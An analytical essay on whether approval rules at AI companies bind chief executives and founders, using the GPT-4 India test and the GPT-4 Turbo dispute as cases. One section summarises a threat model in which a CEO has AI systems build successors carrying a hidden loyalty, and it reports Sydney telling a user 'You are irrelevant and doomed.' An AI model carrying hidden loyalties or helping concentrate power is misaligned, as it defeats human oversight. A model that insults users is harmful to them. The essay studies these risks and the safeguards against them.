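# Whether multi-party approval rules bind chief executives and founders

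## What an approval rule is and how a senior person can escape it

Some companies that build advanced AI systems do not let one person alone decide to release a new model or take other steps that could cause large-scale harm. An *approval rule* requires named people or committees, other than the person who wants to act, to agree before anyone carries out the act. These people or committees are the rule's *approvers*. Such rules work reasonably well on ordinary staff, but it is much less clear that they work on the person who runs or founded the company.

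The idea is older than AI. Banks require two signatures on a large payment, and security engineers call the practice dual authorization or two-person control. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines dual authorization as a system that prevents anyone from accessing certain resources alone. At least two authorized people must be present and act, and each must be able to notice if something is wrong. That ability matters because an approver who cannot judge a request adds only a signature.

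Take an invented company whose rule says that a new model needs three signatures before the public can use it. The work divides like this:

| Role | Who holds it | Can the chief executive dismiss them? |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes the release | Head of product | Yes |
| Approves it | Head of safety testing | Yes |
| Approves it | Head of security | Yes |
| Approves it | Director who chairs the board's safety committee | No |
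| Executes it | Engineer who switches on public access | Yes |
| Checks afterwards | Internal auditor | Perhaps, if the board agrees |

When the head of product wants the release, the arrangement mostly works as designed. If the head of safety testing says no, the head of product can complain but cannot cut that person's pay. But if the chief executive wants the release, the request comes from someone who appoints, pays and can dismiss most of the people in the table. Of the three approvers, only the outside director has a job that does not depend on the chief executive. People in a company are also used to treating the chief executive's word as the company's decision, so an engineer whom the chief executive tells to "go ahead" may never think to ask where the signatures are.

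### Four ways round the rule

A chief executive who wants to proceed can get past the three signatures in four ways.

- *Bypass* is carrying out the act without asking the approvers. The chief executive rings the engineer on a Friday night and tells them to switch the model on for one large customer.
- *False clearance* is telling others, wrongly, that the approvers agreed or that the act did not need their agreement. The chief executive writes to the staff that the lawyers consider this version a minor update, exempt from the rule, when the lawyers gave no such opinion.
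- *Override* is setting aside the approvers' refusal, whether or not the rules allow it. The head of safety testing declines to sign, and the chief executive releases the model anyway.
- *Replacement* is removing the approvers, or changing the rule, so that consent follows. The head of safety testing refuses in March and is out of the job in April, and the successor signs in May.

Replacement is harder to detect from the paperwork than bypass or override. Bypass leaves signatures missing and override leaves a written refusal, but replacement leaves a complete file with three genuine signatures, and it may break no law. The threat of replacement can also be enough, without anyone losing a job. An approver who saw a predecessor removed has a good reason to sign the next time, and an auditor could not tell from the file that the signature was given under pressure.

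Some rules permit override. If a rule lets the chief executive make the final decision after hearing the approvers, a release over their objections follows the rule, which imposes only a duty to consult. False clearance can be an honest mistake, as when a chief executive misremembers what the lawyers said. The approvers lose their say whether the chief executive was mistaken or lying, though a company would want to respond differently in each case.

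Bypass and override are the easiest pair to confuse, since in both cases the model is released without the approvers' consent. But in a bypass nobody asks the approvers, so it is very weak evidence of whether they would have stood firm. The dispute over an early test of GPT-4 in India is partly about this distinction.

### Hired chief executives and founders

A board of directors normally hires the chief executive and can dismiss them, so a hired chief executive who overrides the head of safety testing may have to explain the decision to the board. If one of the approvers is a director, they can take a refusal straight to the rest of the board.

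A founder with enough votes to choose the directors faces no such threat. A director who refuses to sign is then in much the same position as the head of safety testing. Fortune (2025), reporting on the AI start-up Thinking Machines Lab, quoted the view that when one founder can win every board vote, the other directors' role in key decisions "is effectively removed." The extreme case is Elon Musk's position at SpaceX, which Fortune (2026) reported had acquired his AI company xAI. According to Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026), the votes attached to Musk's shares mean that nobody else can remove him as chief executive.

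Whether a senior person can escape an approval rule depends on their control of the company, and being a founder is a poor guide to that. A founder without the votes is in the same legal position as a hired chief executive. Dario Amodei co-founded Anthropic and runs it, and TweakTown's *Anthropic's CEO confirms he can be fired as CEO* reports his statement that the company can dismiss him. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that, under the share structure in Anthropic's stock-market filing, the seven co-founders jointly hold 50.1% of the vote on most matters, but a separate trust elects a majority of the directors.

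A founder can also have control without holding the votes. The investor Justin Stevens told Fortune that founder-friendly terms sometimes only formalize the control a founder already has. A founder whose staff would leave with them has power over the board, however few shares they own.

### Why bind the person at the top

The most ordinary reason is error. A chief executive who hears every day from investors, customers and the sales department, and reads about rivals' latest releases, can sincerely come to believe that a model is ready when it is not. Staff at AI companies have complained about this pressure for years. Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety research team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products," as CBS News' *OpenAI leader Jan Leike resigns* reported. In November 2026 The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers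 warn new AI models may be too powerful*, citing Axios, described staff at both companies accusing management of putting the race above safety. These accusations come from one side and do not establish that any particular release was a mistake, but they make it hard to assume that the chief executive is least exposed to the pressure.

Impersonation is another reason to bind the chief executive, even a trusted one. A rule that exempts the chief executive also exempts anyone who can pass for them, with a stolen password or a cloned voice. The more senior the exempt person, the more an impostor gains. An honest chief executive who wants protection from impostors therefore has to accept the rule too.

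The most alarming reason is that a company's own leaders might use advanced AI to seize power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Seizing a state has always taken many people, such as soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse or warn someone. AI systems that can do those people's work, and that obey one person, would remove this check. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a chief executive who replaces staff with obedient AI systems, then orders them to build the next generation with a hidden loyalty to the chief executive. Each generation passes the loyalty to the next, until a government or an army relies on systems that have it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on the AI that companies use internally, also says that a coup of this sort could need only a small group.

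Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar conclude that security inside an AI company has to hold against its most senior people, whom they regard as the largest insider threat. Several of their proposals are approval rules or similar measures. More than one person would have to approve access to a model without its safety guardrails, and several people would review all the code used to develop a model. The company would also split development between teams so that nobody could insert a hidden loyalty alone. One team might write the document that says how the model should behave, a second might turn it into training data, and a third might do the training. After training, the company would take a digital fingerprint of the model and keep copies in several places, so that people could check later that nobody had altered it.

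Forethought acknowledges that two people could conspire to write and approve the same malicious code. A powerful leader could also remove many of the safeguards, and internal company policies are easier to remove than laws, just as they are easier to set up. But Forethought argues that many leaders would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, and a modest safeguard may be enough to deny them one. Leaders would also find it harder to justify removing safeguards that barely reduce productivity. This seems right about opportunists, but it is less reassuring about a determined founder who controls the board and can replace the policy with a few signatures.

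These arguments rest on scenarios and assume AI far more capable than the systems that existed in April 2025. Estimates of the danger are guesses. AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* gives the team's estimates of the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, which range from 2% to 20%, assuming AI systems do not take over themselves. Still, the scenario shows that approval rules in general rely on someone involved being willing to say no. A chief executive who replaces the engineer with an obedient AI system has one fewer person to persuade.

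A company could try to build the refusal into its AI system. Anthropic publishes a document describing the values it wants its model Claude to have. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay published by the California Law Review, quotes a passage saying that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself." An AI system that did this would act as a kind of extra approver, though Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that Claude's behavior may not always match the document. The refusal also comes from training, and whoever controls the training can remove it. The approval rule would therefore have to cover who may change the training.

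### The case for one decision-maker

Many people who run companies would object that one accountable person should decide. Requiring three signatures can leave nobody feeling responsible for the outcome, because the head of security assumes that the head of safety testing checked the hard part, and the director assumes that both of them did. A chief executive who decides alone knows that they will be blamed if the decision is wrong. Companies with strong founders can also pursue aims that a cautious committee would reject, which is the usual argument for giving founders extra votes, according to Fortune.

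Some share-return figures favor founders, but they do not bear much on approval rules. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found that technology companies that listed in the United States since 1980 with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points, according to Lichtenberg. Founders who can demand extra votes may well be the ones whose companies already looked strongest. Share returns also leave out harm to people who own no shares, which is most of what a release rule is meant to prevent. A company can also require a second signature for a specific dangerous act even if its founder holds every vote.

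The argument from accountability also has a gap, because it assumes that someone can hold the one person to account. That is plausible for a hired chief executive but much less so at SpaceX. Before the share sale, three public pension officials from New York and California protested that removing Musk would require his own vote (Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, in *Letter to SpaceX*). The less a board can do to a chief executive after a decision, the stronger the case for requiring agreement beforehand.

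Committees are also slow, which is a stronger objection. The security control reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization* requires two people to approve certain privileged commands, but its guidance tells organizations to consider the risk of this requirement where public safety needs an immediate response. It also suggests rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion. An AI company should probably require several approvals to release a model, since a release can usually wait a week for three signatures. But one person should be able to switch off a model that is doing damage, because waiting for more approvals would prolong the harm.

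### What would show that a rule binds

A record of approvals, however long, does little to show whether an approval rule works. If a company publishes a list of forty releases, each with the three required signatures, its approvers may have studied every model and been willing to stop a bad one, or they may have signed whatever the chief executive sent them.

A refusal that held against a chief executive who wanted to proceed would distinguish them. The chief executive must have wanted the release because a refusal that everyone welcomes does not test the rule. For the refusal to have held, the release must not have happened by any route. The approvers must also have kept their posts, and the rule its wording, for long enough afterwards to rule out replacement.

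A good rule could go years without passing this test, because a chief executive who expects a refusal may never make the proposal. In that case the rule has worked without leaving a record, so the lack of a recorded refusal does not prove that a rule is ineffective. Outsiders then have to judge by weaker signs, such as who can dismiss the approvers and whether the approvers have the staff to form their own view. One of OpenAI's sharpest critics told Fortune (2025) that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the company's safety panel of directors, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, particularly if the group could hire people.

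In September 2026 OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar," as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. A company that sacrifices a release for safety deserves some credit. But the decision would be evidence of a binding rule only if Sam Altman, the chief executive, had wanted to release the model and the approvers had stopped him.

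## The GPT-4 test in India and the December 2022 board meeting

In 2022 Microsoft let people in India use an early version of OpenAI's language model GPT-4 through its Bing search engine. OpenAI did not release GPT-4 to the general public until March 2023. A joint body of the two companies was supposed to review such models before release, and it had not approved this one. That December Sam Altman spent many hours briefing OpenAI's directors and never mentioned the test, according to The New Yorker.

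Microsoft gave users access to the model. The complaint against Altman concerns what he told the directors afterwards and what he left out. The evidence does not support the claim that he overruled his safety staff.

Two boards were involved. The joint review body was the *Deployment Safety Board* (DSB). OpenAI's board of directors, whose members are called "the directors" below, could dismiss Altman.

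### What the Deployment Safety Board was for

Microsoft has worked with OpenAI since 2019 and has invested billions of dollars in it. OpenAI develops its models on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft builds those models into its own products. A new model could therefore reach the public through either company, so a rule that bound only OpenAI's staff would not have stopped Microsoft from releasing one.

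Microsoft (2023) described the DSB in a paper for the UK government's AI Safety Summit. AGORA's archive copy, *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* (2023), dates the paper to 26 October 2023. The companies set up the DSB's processes in 2021, when no law or outside commitment required them to. They agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed review before its "first release or downstream deployment." Downstream deployment here means putting the model into a product, as Microsoft did with Bing.

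For each review, staff wrote up how the two companies had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. The write-up could cover adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and evaluations by outsiders. Microsoft then ran its own safety review of the finished product. Under these rules, a chatbot built on GPT-4 had to pass two reviews before anyone in India could use it.

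Microsoft also wrote that the companies had used the DSB process on several models, "including GPT-4." This can be true even though Indian users had the model first, since the DSB could have reviewed GPT-4 between the test and the public launch. But the passage on the DSB does not mention India, and neither does Microsoft's description of how it tested the Bing chatbot before its "limited release preview." Someone reading the paper in October 2023 would have had no reason to suspect that outside users had ever had a model before the DSB reviewed it. A company that wants credit for a review needs to give both the date of the review and the date an outsider first used the model.

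It is also unclear how much power the DSB had. Microsoft's paper describes its role as review, and a body that reviews may only give advice. OpenAI used a stronger word in July 2024, when it told a group of senators that the DSB would "approve decisions to deploy models above a certain capability threshold." The next month, three years after the companies set up the DSB, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan quoted that line in a letter to Altman (Office of Senator Warren, 2024). They asked him what the threshold was and how the DSB reached its decisions. They also requested a flowchart showing who could veto a release and when someone else could overrule the veto.

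### The chatbot in India

Microsoft had been testing a chat feature in India, code-named Sydney, before GPT-4 existed. Caitlin Roulston, a company spokesperson, said in February 2023 that testing began in late 2020 with "earlier models." Microsoft put GPT-4 into the Indian version of Bing in 2022, but the month is not public.

On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user named Deepa Gupta posted a complaint on Microsoft's support forum. According to *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023), the chatbot Sydney turned rude after Gupta compared it to another robot. When Gupta threatened to report it, it replied that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Semafor reported that another user wanted Microsoft to remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who replied did not seem to know what the product was and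 asked whether this was a Bing issue.

Almost nobody outside the forum noticed until February 2023. That month, Microsoft launched the new Bing, and the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it was in love with him. Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data company Nomic, then found Gupta's post and pointed out that it described the same behavior.

The post is weak evidence that Gupta was talking to GPT-4. Fortune could not confirm that the replies were genuine, although they resembled what Roose and others saw later. An older model could also have insulted a user. Roulston's statement does not settle the matter, because it covers only the models Microsoft used when the testing began, which could not have included GPT-4, and not the model that was answering Gupta two years later. The evidence that GPT-4 was used in India at all comes from people at OpenAI and from Microsoft's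 eventual admission.

The missed review may have an innocent explanation, though nobody has confirmed it. Sydney was already running in India when GPT-4 became available. A team that swaps a new model into an existing test may think of this as an upgrade and never ask whether it counts as a first release. If that is what happened, the companies' rule applied to models, but the product team was thinking about features. The companies could fix this by requiring approval for any outside use of a new model, however small the test or old the product.

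The complaints also did not reach the Microsoft executive in charge. In February 2023, Mikhail Parakhin, who ran the company's advertising and web services, wrote on Twitter that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type." Users in India had reported the fault the previous November, and Parakhin later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. The usual defense of an early test is that a company learns things from real users that it cannot learn in a laboratory. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, made roughly that argument about Roose's conversation. The argument is reasonable for small trials in general, but it is weaker when the executive in charge doesn't learn what users have reported. The DSB might not have prevented this, but a reviewer who has to approve a trial would normally ask who is going to read the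 complaints.

### Microsoft's denial and its reversal

The missing approval became public on 4 June 2024, when The New York Times published an article by Roose. In it, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the DSB's approval. Because Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI and not at Microsoft, he was better placed to know whether the DSB had approved the test than who at Microsoft had ordered it.

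Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw told the Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4. The company later confirmed that they had.

Reports disagree about when Microsoft reversed its denial. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), from an Indian news outlet, places the reversal after The New Yorker published its investigation in April 2026. That date is too late, because Warren and Trahan had already described both the denial and the reversal in their letter of 8 August 2024. Microsoft must have changed its account between 4 June and 8 August 2024. The letter cites only Roose's article for the reversal, so the Times probably added the correction to that article after it first appeared, perhaps within days.

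How much Microsoft admitted is also slightly unclear. Madhyamam reports that Microsoft confirmed testing GPT-4 on Bing in India, an admission only about which model it used. Warren and Trahan wrote that Microsoft had admitted using the model "prior to safety approval," which also concedes that approval was missing. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, has since said under oath that the DSB had not evaluated the model, so Warren and Trahan's broader account is probably correct.

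Shaw may simply have repeated what a product team told him. But for about a year and a half between Gupta's complaint and the admission, outsiders had no way to check, because only the two companies knew which model was running and what the DSB had seen. Former OpenAI staff also had a strong reason to keep quiet. As Warren and Trahan noted, until May 2024 the company's exit agreements threatened to take away departing employees' vested shares if they criticized it. OpenAI then said it would stop enforcing those clauses, and Kokotajlo's account appeared in the Times less than two weeks later.

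### What the directors heard in December 2022

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published the fullest account of the December meeting in The New Yorker in April 2026. They drew on more than a hundred interviews and on internal documents, including memos by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, who left to co-found Anthropic. They report that Altman assured the directors that features planned for GPT-4 had safety approval. Helen Toner, a director who worked on AI policy, asked for documentation and found that two of the features had not been approved.

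An earlier account matches this. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes an excerpt from a book by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. According to Hagey, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. That leaves two unapproved, as in the later account. Both accounts may depend on Toner's memory and documents, however, so they should not count as independent confirmations.

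The India test came up by accident when an employee took Tasha McCauley, another director, aside as she left the meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Farrow and Marantz, whose account the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*, write that Altman had "neglected to mention" it. They also quote Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, who said of the incident, "It just was kind of completely ignored."

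The features and the India test both involve GPT-4, the DSB and the same meeting, but they raise different complaints. Altman allegedly told the directors that the DSB had approved features that it had not approved. The complaint about the India test is that he did not mention it to them, and nobody alleges that he said the DSB had cleared it. These accounts also do not say that OpenAI released the two unapproved features before the DSB had dealt with them.

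How serious Altman's silence was depends on what he knew, and the reports are unclear on this. "Neglected to mention" implies that he knew about the test. Madhyamam, summarizing the same investigation, writes that OpenAI's leadership did not hear about the test at the time, but also that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against it. Both could be true if the advice came from junior staff, but it would be odd for staff to warn Microsoft against the test without any leader hearing of it.

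Madhyamam may have mixed in a different story. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of rolling out Bing's chatbot with an unreleased version of GPT-4. Nothing ties that warning to the Indian trial. Even if OpenAI did advise against the trial, the case would not be an override, because the DSB was the approver and nobody reports that it refused.

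At least one OpenAI employee knew about the breach by December and was worried enough to approach a director in person. If a junior employee knew and the chief executive did not, OpenAI had a reporting problem. That would be less serious than concealment, but the public evidence is not enough to establish which occurred.

It is also unclear whether the statement about the features was a lie or a mistake. A chief executive with three requests before the same committee could misremember how many had been approved, or say "approved" about something still under review. But Farrow and Marantz write that the memos accuse Altman of dissembling about safety requirements, among many other things. They also describe an episode in early 2024 in which Altman told staff that the safety teams had been "looped in" on a plan for a huge chip company. Jan Leike, a safety researcher, sent a message urging him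 not to suggest falsely that the effort had approval. Most of these accusations come from people who had fallen out with Altman, and Farrow and Marantz say the documents contain no smoking gun. Even so, a second report of a false claim about approval makes it harder to excuse the first as a mistake.

Neither Altman nor OpenAI seems to have responded publicly to the India story. Altman responded to several other episodes in the same article, usually by disputing the description or saying he did not remember.

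The directors found the error about the features because Toner asked to see the paperwork, and they learned about the India test because an employee happened to stop McCauley as she was leaving. Neither piece of information came from the person whose job was to supply it. Piedmont Exedra reported that McCauley, in a deposition a jury heard in May 2026 during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, said OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed. She also said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." Those doubts, which had other causes too, including a later dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, led to Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023.

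David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the same jury that a nonprofit's directors oversee its managers and do not run the organization, and that failing to give them complete and reliable information was unacceptable. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he was assuming that their version of the facts was true. But his description of the directors' job is ordinary. Because directors do not manage the company, they get most of their information from its managers, so a false report to them does a lot of damage.

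### Whether the test did any harm

Campbell testified on the same day. She had joined OpenAI in 2021 and worked on the team that studied the risks of much more capable AI, and she left in 2024 after the company disbanded the team. She testified that OpenAI had shifted from research towards products, and Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026) reports that she gave the Indian deployment as an example. According to TechCrunch, she said that the model posed no great risk but that the precedent mattered.

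Her testimony that this model was not very dangerous is more credible because Musk's lawyers called her as a witness, and they wanted the jury to think that OpenAI had been reckless. The known effects in India, insulting and unhinged replies to some users, fit her description. The blogger thezvi argues that the test did lasting damage by putting the character of Sydney into the text from which later models learn. That damage seems hard to attribute to the test in India, since the worldwide coverage of February 2023 produced far more writing about Sydney than a few forum posts did.

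Her point about precedent applies even when a model is harmless. An approval rule is easiest to follow then, because the approvers will probably say yes and the delay is short. If a company skips the rule anyway and no one is harmed, its staff learn that the rule is optional. They will remember this when the approvers might really refuse a model and far more money depends on the answer.

A company undermines the approval rule if it decides by itself that a trial it wants to run is too small to need approval. Someone at Microsoft could reasonably argue that a small trial of a fairly safe model should not need the same scrutiny as a worldwide launch, and many sensible rules do scale with risk. But the DSB could have agreed in advance to a lighter procedure for small trials, or approved this one in an afternoon.

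### Who failed, and how

The three complaints belong in different categories, and the evidence for them is of different strength.

| What happened | Who is responsible | Kind of failure | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 reached Bing users in India before the DSB approved it | Microsoft | Bypass | Microsoft's reversal in 2024, Campbell's testimony |
| The directors heard that the DSB had approved features that it had not | Altman | False clearance, honest or not | Hagey, The New Yorker |
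| The directors did not hear about India from the chief executive | Altman, if he knew | Failure to report | The New Yorker |

Failure to report a bypass removes the threat behind an approval rule, because directors who do not know about the bypass cannot punish it, press the partner about it or change the rule to prevent another. It is separate from the four ways round an approval rule, because the test was over or under way by the time of the board meeting and the directors were not its approvers.

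The bypass is the best established of the three, but the least informative about chief executives. Nobody has said publicly who at Microsoft decided to put GPT-4 into the Indian test. If it was Satya Nadella, the chief executive, then a powerful leader ignored an approval rule with little consequence. If it was a product manager who had barely heard of the DSB, then the company had failed to tell its staff the rules, which is a much more ordinary problem. In either case, the DSB never had the chance to refuse, so the test does not show whether Microsoft would have obeyed a refusal.

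The India test does show how little an agreement between two companies can do when one of them already has the model. OpenAI's managers could not discipline Microsoft's engineers. They could have complained to Microsoft's Responsible AI Council, chaired by Kevin Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, or threatened to withhold the next model. But OpenAI relied on Microsoft for both money and computing power, so carrying out any threat would have hurt OpenAI too. It is unknown whether the DSB had a penalty of its own, but Hilton's remark that people ignored the incident suggests that it did not impose one. A technical lock that kept the model from running for the public until the DSB released it would have depended much less on Microsoft's goodwill.

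The false clearance involves the chief executive more directly. Altman could mislead the directors about the DSB without overriding it, because they learned of its decisions through him. Toner could correct the record only because there were documents and she thought to ask for them. If the DSB had reported directly to the directors, listing its decisions and any model released without a decision, they would have known about the two features and the India test without relying on Altman.

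## GPT-4 Turbo and the dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 6 November 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 that could take in much longer documents. Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, later testified that before the release Altman had told her the legal department said the model did not need to go to the DSB. She said she checked with the company's top lawyer, concluded that this was untrue, and sent the model to the DSB. Eleven days after the release, OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman. Five days later he had his job back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

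If Murati's account is right, Altman gave a false clearance and a colleague caught it. The dismissal tested a different safeguard, the threat of losing the job, which is supposed to make a hired chief executive follow approval rules.

### What Murati said under oath

The jury in Musk v. Altman watched Murati's video deposition on 6 May 2026. A lawyer asked her whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth about the legal department, and she answered, "No." She had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI in 2021 as its general counsel, and his account did not match Altman's. *Openai musk v altman mira murati* (2026), a copy of a report from The Verge, gives the fullest account of this part of her testimony.

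The Verge's report refers only to "a new AI model." According to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*, The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo. Ilya Sutskever's deposition supports this, because the lawyer questioning him about Kwon and the DSB called the dispute "the Turbo matter."

The words "as you understand it" limit what her answer proves. Murati knew what Altman and Kwon had each told her, but not necessarily everything the lawyers had told Altman. Another lawyer might have given him a different answer, or Kwon might have made an imprecise remark that Altman took for a ruling. GPT-4 Turbo was also a revision of an existing model, so someone could honestly have thought it needed no new review.

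Altman allegedly gave the directors a similar false assurance about the DSB in December 2022, which makes it harder to accept that his assurance about GPT-4 Turbo was an honest mistake.

Murati is not a neutral witness, since she now runs Thinking Machines Lab, a competitor of OpenAI, and her other evidence about Altman was unflattering. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports her complaint that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite to another person." When a lawyer asked whether she had found Altman candid by the fall of 2023, she said "not always" after a long pause, according to a reporter's notes reproduced by Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*.

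But some of her testimony did not help Musk's side. She said that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive in 2023, and she described her criticism of him as "completely management related." If she had wanted to do as much damage as possible, she would probably have called the episode a safety scandal.

Murati complained that Altman made a hard job harder by not leading clearly. She did not say that GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous or that he was trying to hide a danger, so OpenAI's defenders could fairly use her remark to argue that the dispute was about office politics. But deciding which models go to review was part of that job, so a false account of the lawyers' advice was a safety matter as well as a management one.

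### Why the check worked

Murati could easily check Altman's claim because he had attributed the exemption to a particular department, and she was senior enough to ask its head, Kwon, and get an answer. An engineer several levels down might not have known Kwon, and might have worried about seeming to call the chief executive a liar.

She also did not have to disobey Altman openly to send the model to the DSB. By her account, he had said a review was unnecessary, which is different from forbidding one, so she could take the cautious course without asking him to back down. Her testimony shows how a senior colleague can stop a false clearance from taking effect, but it is weak evidence of what she would have done if Altman had ordered her to skip the review. It also leaves open what the DSB would have done if it had objected to the model and Altman had still wanted to release it.

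A company could make this kind of check part of the rule by letting only the approvers declare a model exempt, and only in writing. A chief executive's report of a lawyer's opinion would then not exempt the model, and an engineer who heard such a report could ask for the written exemption without accusing anyone. Lawyers could still advise the approvers on how to read the rule. At OpenAI, the exemption seems to have been passed on by word of mouth, and the review went ahead because the person who heard about it was suspicious and senior.

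### Sutskever's memo is not a second witness

Sutskever, then a director, made the same accusation in a 52-page memo to the board's independent directors in the fall of 2023. On the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying," and one section was headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB." Sutskever's deposition of 1 October 2025 shows that the memo is not independent support for Murati.

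He testified that all the screenshots in that section came from Murati. He had not spoken to Kwon about the matter. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo went through the DSB. A lawyer for OpenAI, Sarah Eddy, asked whether he knew if Altman had supported or opposed sending it there, and he replied, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it." He had thought at the time that he knew, based on secondhand knowledge.

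Sutskever's memo also included claims about how Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had left earlier jobs. He got both claims from Murati and checked neither with the people who could have confirmed them. He said he had "fully believed" what she told him, and that the experience had taught him the importance of firsthand knowledge and that secondhand knowledge ought to prompt further investigation.

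The memo still has some value as evidence because it shows that Murati was giving this account in 2023, before Musk sued and before she had a rival company to promote. Screenshots made at the time are also better evidence than a three-year-old memory, at least if they show Kwon's own words. But Murati, the memo and the screenshots amount to one source with good records. Kwon would be the obvious second source, since he knows what he told Altman.

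### Whether the model skipped review

Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, made a more serious accusation to the jury. According to Piedmont Exedra, he argued that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none. Murati's testimony fits the second claim but conflicts with the first, because she said that she sent the model to the DSB.

In Molo's version, the false clearance let a model reach the public without the DSB ever seeing it, whereas in Murati's it did not lead to a bypass. Murati's version deserves more weight because she was involved and spoke under oath, while Molo's is a lawyer's contention, which is not evidence.

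The accounts can be partly reconciled, since OpenAI may have sent GPT-4 Turbo to the DSB for review and released it before the DSB decided. This is speculation, and Murati's testimony does not suggest it. A dated record of the DSB's decision would settle the question.

Molo used his version when he questioned David Schizer, the expert witness on nonprofits, whose answers assumed it was true. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe, because AI safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission. He estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 from the case so far. He had never testified as an expert before.

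Randall Jackson, a lawyer for Microsoft, attacked Schizer for knowing nothing about AI technology. Schizer replied that he did not need to know about it to judge what a nonprofit's board should do, which seems right. The larger weakness in his opinion is that one of the facts he assumed, the release without review, is probably false. That leaves his view that directors should not tolerate a chief executive who misstates whether a safety review is required, which one can accept without an expert's help.

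### Altman's answers

Altman testified on 12 May 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman testifies in landmark OpenAI trial* (2026) reports that he denied misleading anyone in the company or fostering a "toxic culture of lying." He described the events of 2023 as "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" and said he was "not trying to deceive the board."

Molo began his cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman replied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). When Molo said that business associates had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman said he had heard people say that.

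Altman's denial that he misled anyone in the company must cover Murati too. But his answers are general, and he does not say who in the legal department told him that GPT-4 Turbo was exempt, or whether he remembers telling Murati so. Either "misunderstandings" or Murati's version could describe the episode accurately.

Credibility was central to the closing arguments. In Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, Molo tells the jurors that the defendants cannot win if the jurors do not believe Altman. Eddy answered that every other important witness and all the documents corroborated Altman. She was comparing him with Musk and may have been right about their dispute, but Murati plainly contradicted Altman on GPT-4 Turbo.

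### The jury decided only that Musk sued too late

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, the nine jurors took two hours to find against Musk. They found that he had missed the three-year time limit and did not rule on the merits (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The verdict form shows answers only to the questions about timing (The Decoder, 2026). The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict as the court's own and dismissed the claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). She also dismissed the claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI to breach its duties.

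The court therefore neither cleared Altman over GPT-4 Turbo nor found against him. A verdict on the merits might not have done so either. Musk's claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment concerned OpenAI's change from a charity into a business, and the jurors could have decided them without deciding what Altman said to Murati about the DSB. The trial is useful for this question because it put testimony on the record under penalty of perjury.

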